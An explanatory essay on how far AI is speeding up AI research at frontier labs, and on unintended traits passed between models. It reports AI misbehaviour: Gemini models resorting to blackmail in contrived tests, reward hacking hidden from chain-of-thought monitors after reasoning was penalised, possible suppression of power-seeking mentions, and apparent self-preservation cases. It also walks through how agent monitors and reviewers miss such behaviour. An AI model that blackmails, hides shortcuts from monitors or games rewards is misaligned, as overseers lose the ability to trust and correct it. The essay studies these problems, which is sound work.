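By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have said Claude's share is 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

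Estimates of how much Anthropic's overall progress has sped up only go up to about threefold, so the amount of code is a poor guide to the pace of research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains part of the difference. If coding takes up a share *p* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher gets through the same work only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Some of the extra code may also be worthless. In a note for METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa suggests that researchers may write some of it because programming with AI is fun.

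Anthropic also surveyed its research teams in March 2026. The median estimate among 130 respondents was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) similarly considered a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

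In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. In another case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging flag responsible by testing one setting at a time, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix.

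Claude found the cause in that case instead of just keeping whichever change scored best, but it was diagnosing the software around the network rather than the network itself. Such repairs, like AlphaEvolve's faster matrix code, let a company train a model sooner or at lower cost without changing what the model learns.

### Experiments with a set goal

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models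 is more informative because they all started with the same code.

This is the familiar loop of changing something, measuring the result and keeping what works. People decided in advance how to score the results, as in Anthropic's April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision.

Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in research. It reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, better in 51% of cases and the one from Mythos Preview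 better in 64%.

Models have an advantage in this comparison because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. In a footnote, the essay reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a share *b* of a researcher's decisions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second. Then

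share of steps on which the model does better = 0.64 · *b* + 0.20 · (1 − *b*).

If a researcher goes astray in one decision out of five, the model's suggestion is better 29% of the time. It would be better more than half the time only if the researcher went astray in over two thirds of decisions. Most real decisions probably fall between these two sets, so this estimate is rough, but it gives little reason to let the model choose every step. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers can recognise its good suggestions.

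### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

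The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level. No work reached AL5, but more than 90% involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

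Claude was therefore estimating its own contribution, and a second Claude acting as judge would not correct a bias they share. The percentage measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much that work improves the next model. A company could automate most of its research tasks and still depend on people for the few decisions that matter most.

### What "twice as fast" means

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

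METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, but this does not mean that its models are twice as capable.

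The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The scores of internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who sees only the public models could reach that conclusion.

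METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models. But it thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, when progress began to speed up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

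Outsiders cannot check the 80% and must rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove anything that "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret much of it, so publishing everything might not settle the matter.

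Other researchers have tried to work out what a doubling implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on two things:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier.

The multiplier is how much more a company gets out of the same computing power by using better methods. Suppose training compute and the multiplier used to contribute equally to growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multiplier has to grow three times as fast as before to double the overall growth rate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a range of two to three.

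Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Kwa had guessed that a factor of about 3.5 would be enough to double overall progress. Such figures depend heavily on the assumed model.

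Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much credit AI deserves. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling both inputs would double progress, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can buy more computing power for experiments without using more to train its final models. The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI could make good use of it, one could also credit AI with the effect of that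 computing power.

### A threshold and a rating

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that the factor plausibly exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed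 the company's early warning threshold.

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's findings, published the same week, that Anthropic had already crossed it. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic can reach the threshold before its present models have doubled the pace. Reaching it that way would rest partly on a forecast and would not independently confirm METR's estimate.

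On November 17, 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement but placed the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that Astra was the first released model to receive the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate group of evaluations for AI self-improvement. The rating describes what the model can do, not how much OpenAI's research has sped up or how much of GPT-6.2 was built by earlier models.

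Outsiders seldom see this work. In October, the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

### Data, grading and insight into mechanisms

The published figures mostly cover code and experiments, but Epoch AI thinks most progress in AI software might come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, a model that writes, selects or grades training examples could matter more than one that writes most of the code. Anthropic has used models to grade training data since Constitutional AI, but neither its 80% figure for merged code nor its 26% figure for research work measures how much this grading improves a new Claude.

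Figures for computing power don't separate the routes either. Denain and Wu explain that before the final training run, companies spend computing power on experiments, on generating synthetic data, and on models they never release. A single total for research compute therefore combines searching for better methods with producing better data. An Anthropic slide for investors showed the efficiency of pretraining rising faster than before, but Way Into AI points out that the slide's axis had no numbers. Better data, a new network design or a better optimizer could each produce the same curve, even if the axis had numbers.

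Anthropic gave METR more detail than this, with separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning and on the computing power in each domain, but the public assessment does not estimate the acceleration, or AI's share of it, for each stage of training. A company could separate some of the causes by training one model with last year's data and this year's methods, and another with the reverse. The comparison would still not show how much AI contributed to the better data or methods.

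Evidence of insight into mechanisms is the hardest to find. None of the examples in *When AI builds itself* involves Claude examining a network's weights to decide how to change them. In the most impressive examples, Claude debugs software, speeds up code against a fixed test, or designs experiments and reads their results. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life". This is consistent with a company using AI to do ordinary trial and error much faster. Understanding the network may help people or models choose better experiments, but Anthropic has published no measure of how much.

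### The "self" and the sales pitch

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. The question applies to Anthropic, where Claude writes code, but engineers set the goals, other copies of Claude check the work, and a successor with different weights receives the benefit. The whole company, including its staff and computers, improves itself. This weakens the comparison with a program that rewrites its own code, but it does not make the acceleration any less real.

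Salvaggio also argues that the measured gains are mainly on tasks whose answers software can check, because reinforcement learning trains models for such tasks. Agents that are copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to the howl of a microphone too near its speaker. In an experiment Salvaggio cites, agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research. They made poor use of feedback and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed.

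This is good evidence against the idea that agents can already run AI research alone. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because Anthropic's researchers still choose the questions and can stop an agent that is making no progress. METR says the link between its benchmark scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing close to self-improving AI. Fortune (2026) noted that the June essay appeared as the company, then worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. METR's assessment came out two weeks before the shares began trading. Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned it, but METR says it took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR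 needs the company's permission for such access, and acknowledges that it could lose this access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

The commercial motive does not fully explain what Anthropic disclosed. In August, the company's public estimate was more cautious than its private one, and the later redactions hid evidence that METR considered stronger than what it could publish. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have had reasons to do the opposite. But Anthropic may have had other reasons for caution, such as avoiding a threshold in its own safety policy.

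### Computing power, judgement and review

Whether the pace keeps rising depends on the parts of the work that AI has not sped up. One is computing power for experiments. In both Cotra's model and Tadepalli's, extra labour brings smaller and smaller gains without it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. Another part is judgement. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so somebody has to decide which ones should get computing power. Favaro and Clark suggest that models may learn this judgement as they learned other skills, and add that most progress is incremental anyway.

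Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company has Claude read every proposed change before an engineer can merge it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. That makes Claude useful as a second reader, but if it writes most of the code and also reviews it, mistakes it tends to overlook can get past both steps.

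Supervision of agents has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026, and an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination. Human reviewers see only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

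## Unintended traits traced through released models

People who read 50 transcripts a week will seldom notice a habit that appears in a small fraction of conversations, especially a harmless one. OpenAI first measured one such habit, the use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", in November 2025. Staff were checking the new GPT-5.1 model for verbal tics after users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across the two words a few times asked them to count those too.

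### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's answers mentioned goblins 175% more often and gremlins 52% more often, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increase did not seem alarming at the time. A few months later, staff and users noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

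The first clue came from "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, whose system prompt told the model to be an enthusiastic mentor and use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. If the word had just been popular online, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

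A playful prompt could explain some of this, but not why each new model used the words more. OpenAI therefore had Codex, its programming agent, examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task without those words, so differences in subject could not explain the result. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward with no preference would have done so in about half.

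OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other conversations. Staff tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that the words became more common in both, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate tripled from 1% to 3% with the prompt, it might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

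OpenAI describes the process as a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of these answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model that learns from the examples produces the word even more readily.

The first three steps need only one model and one reward, but the fourth can carry the habit into a successor. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

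OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy conversations from the comparison. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex's prompt. The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblins back. More than five months passed between the first count and the published explanation.

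The evidence that the reward favoured creature words is strong, because OpenAI measured it directly. The evidence about inheritance is weaker, because OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained a model without the reward, or without the contaminated examples, to see how much each contributed. GPT-5.5 could have picked up the habit from the examples, from the same reward, or from both. Mentions of goblins became more common from model to model, but we cannot tell from this case whether each model passed on more than it had inherited (ρ above 1 in the retention formula) or the reward kept adding more (a large ε).

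### Why deleting examples failed in Gemini

Google DeepMind has found that filtering often works surprisingly badly on its Gemini models, even though OpenAI's word filter is an obvious remedy. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the Gemini research as part of a shift towards aligning the models that Google releases. One reason they give for the shift is that Gemini models may soon drive AI research themselves.

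An earlier experiment had shown how much fine-tuning data matters in Gemini. Google DeepMind fine-tuned pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual examples but left out later stages such as reinforcement learning. These models behaved much like the released versions on tests of alignment dilemmas, refusals and cheating at a programming task. The team had not expected this result and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models. The result is compatible with the goblin case, since a teacher model can acquire a habit through reinforcement learning and then pass it on in the examples it writes.

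Google DeepMind then studied three traits that fine-tuned Gemini models showed and some other models did not. When someone repeatedly told Gemini that it was wrong, it expressed negative emotion. When it summarised documents dated 2026, it sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026. And in a contrived test, it often resorted to blackmail. The team listed seven possible reasons why removing examples of a trait might not remove the trait:

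- *Faint examples.* Mild versions get past the filter, and the model generalises from them.
- *Subliminal learning.* Unrelated text carries the trait from a teacher that started from the same weights.
- *A persona from pretraining.* The model has read about Gemini's character, and fine-tuning teaches it that it is Gemini.
- *A persona from fine-tuning.* The remaining examples suggest a kind of assistant that would also have the trait.
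- *Missing guidance.* The examples do not cover the situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
- *Bad questions.* Some questions encourage the trait even if the answers are flawless, as a diet of nothing but trick questions might.
- *A trait fixed in pretraining.* The model would show it after any fine-tuning.

To separate these, the researchers kept the student and the questions the same and varied which models wrote the answers. They took 10,000 random questions from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without the three traits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each answered all of them. A fourth set of answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, came from Olmo's own data. They then fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

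Date confusion and blackmail persisted after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on Olmo's. Since only the answers differed, neither pretraining nor the questions could be the main cause. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores also tended to follow the teacher's. Subliminal learning in the strict sense is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's questions, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The three traits therefore probably do not come from a single "Gemini" persona.

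The most useful result came from changing only a small group of questions. For date confusion, the researchers picked the 734 questions where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved roleplay.

| Small group of questions | All other questions | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
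| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

So 5 to 7% of the answers were enough to cause the trait, and replacing them was enough to remove it, but deleting them did almost nothing. A likely reason is that a replacement shows the student a different way to behave, while after a deletion the student still generalises from everything else the teacher wrote. Google DeepMind does not know whether the student generalises from faint traces of the trait or from a broader persona.

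Blackmail was also much easier to transfer than date confusion. Gemini's answers to just 89 questions, which one of the models had refused, raised the blackmail rate in a student that otherwise learned from Olmo's data. The comparison with Olmo is harder to interpret for this trait, because Olmo hardly ever recognised the opportunity for blackmail and may not have been capable enough.

### The same effect in open models

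An independent researcher has since reproduced much of this with open models. The simplest run cost about $33. Its teacher was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that often expresses distress when told it is wrong. Gemma answered 20,000 questions like those in Olmo's data, and a pretrained Qwen model with 9 billion weights learned from the answers.

The student picked up a much milder form of the distress, and filtering did not remove it. A judge model flagged 1,011 answers with even slight negative emotion, and a student trained on the rest averaged 0.68 on a ten-point scale. Combining several judging passes removed almost twice as many answers but lowered the average only to 0.63, still above that of a student taught by Llama. The researcher also deleted every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student then stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as negative,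 which is evidence against the idea that the negativity came from a persona learned in pretraining.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every test. Training on its answers raised the blackmail rate of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 questions related to roleplay left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to those questions with answers from a Qwen model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 9%. Gemma did not pass the trait on to the smaller Qwen model.

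A third experiment trained a small Llama model on answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects the Chinese government censors. A filter found only four answers on such subjects among the 20,000. After training on the rest, the Llama model denied about 35% of the facts in the test, up from about 1%. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers lowered this to about 5%.

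In all three experiments, teacher and student came from different model families, so strict subliminal learning is again unlikely. But the researcher trained only small corrections to the weights, with a high learning rate. The researcher also could not test date confusion, because none of the available teachers showed it. Some of the effect may also come from related content that the filters were not designed to catch, such as answers about politics in general.

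Replacing answers works only if a developer can find the right questions, and the link between roleplay and blackmail was not obvious in advance. These results also suggest that OpenAI's word filter might not have got rid of the goblins by itself. OpenAI had also found and removed the reward that was producing them.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Anyone who read the answers could see the goblins, but training can also hide a trait without removing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for misconduct. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour but made it hide its intent.

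Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking) also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; main passage quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words related to hacking, fell by 61% during training. But features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

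Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention about 11 of them. If the total rose by 26%, as the features in the solutions did, it would take 126 at the end and not mention about 46. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, even though unmentioned cheating had roughly quadrupled.

A simple scoring rule can produce this result. In a hypothetical task, an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and earns 1 point. A shortcut always earns 1 point, but loses 0.8 if the grader detects it. The grader detects 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of the others, so the average rewards are

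honest attempt: 0.40

shortcut, mentioned: 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28

shortcut, unmentioned: 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84.

The penalty makes the reward for honest work higher than for an openly discussed shortcut, as the developer intended, but an unmentioned shortcut gets a higher reward than either. Once the model happens to produce some unmentioned shortcuts, reinforcement learning makes them more common, even if the model does not intend to deceive. Honest work would get the highest reward only if the grader detected more than 75% of the unmentioned shortcuts. If the grader could not see the reasoning, mentioning a shortcut would not affect the reward.

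Google's data fit this explanation. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused their decline. The penalty may not have caused the increase in cheating, because reinforcement learning can produce that on its own. Google drew these figures from a small existing run that was not part of any production model, so they do not show that a released Gemini model hides its shortcuts.

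Some released models went through training of this kind. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) of GPT-5.4 Thinking, two smaller models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The error went unnoticed through several releases until a new automated system found it in past training runs. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

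Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. Graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and a general measure of how well people can monitor the models stayed fairly steady. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant as a check, but did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

According to the review, a serious effect could still escape these tests. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If 0.1% of those attempts mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the grader marked them down for it, the penalty would apply to only 15 attempts in a million. Neither test would detect that, but in a large enough training run it might teach the model to leave such goals out of its reasoning. The reviewers guess there is about a 3% chance that the training suppressed something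 of this kind. They add that Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Claude models.

Either mistake could affect later models. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a successor might learn to leave things out of its reasoning even if no grader saw the successor's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the same possibility for Claude. OpenAI says the error did not affect GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 could still have learned from flawed examples written by an affected model. Nobody has yet shown that a released model learned to leave things out of its reasoning in this way.

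### Which traits developers notice

These cases show that the mechanisms seen in small controlled experiments also operate in the systems companies use to build their products. An accidental preference in a reward can spread beyond the setting the reward was meant for, and a teacher model can pass on its habits even after every obvious example of them is removed from the training data. But the cases cannot show how common such traits are or how serious they usually get, because people only trace the traits they have noticed.

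The goblins were unusually easy to find because the word is rare, it looks the same in every answer, and a program can count it in millions of conversations. A tendency to grade a successor's work too leniently has no such marker. If training produced ten conspicuous traits and ten subtle ones, and developers noticed 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, about 94% of the traits they noticed would be conspicuous. If subtle traits also tend to be more serious, published incidents will make the problem look milder than it is.

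Developers look hard for some serious traits, such as blackmail and cheating, but only for those that somebody has thought to test for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model evade monitoring. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. Close investigation can also make a trait look less serious. Shah and Farquhar mention apparent cases of self-preservation that turned out to result from ambiguous instructions.

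Apollo Research worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research to develop a more systematic approach, which is proposed in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures how strongly different training pressures make a chosen trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. OpenAI might have found the faulty reward before the launch if it had tracked creature words this way while training GPT-5.1, but someone would first have had to think of tracking them.
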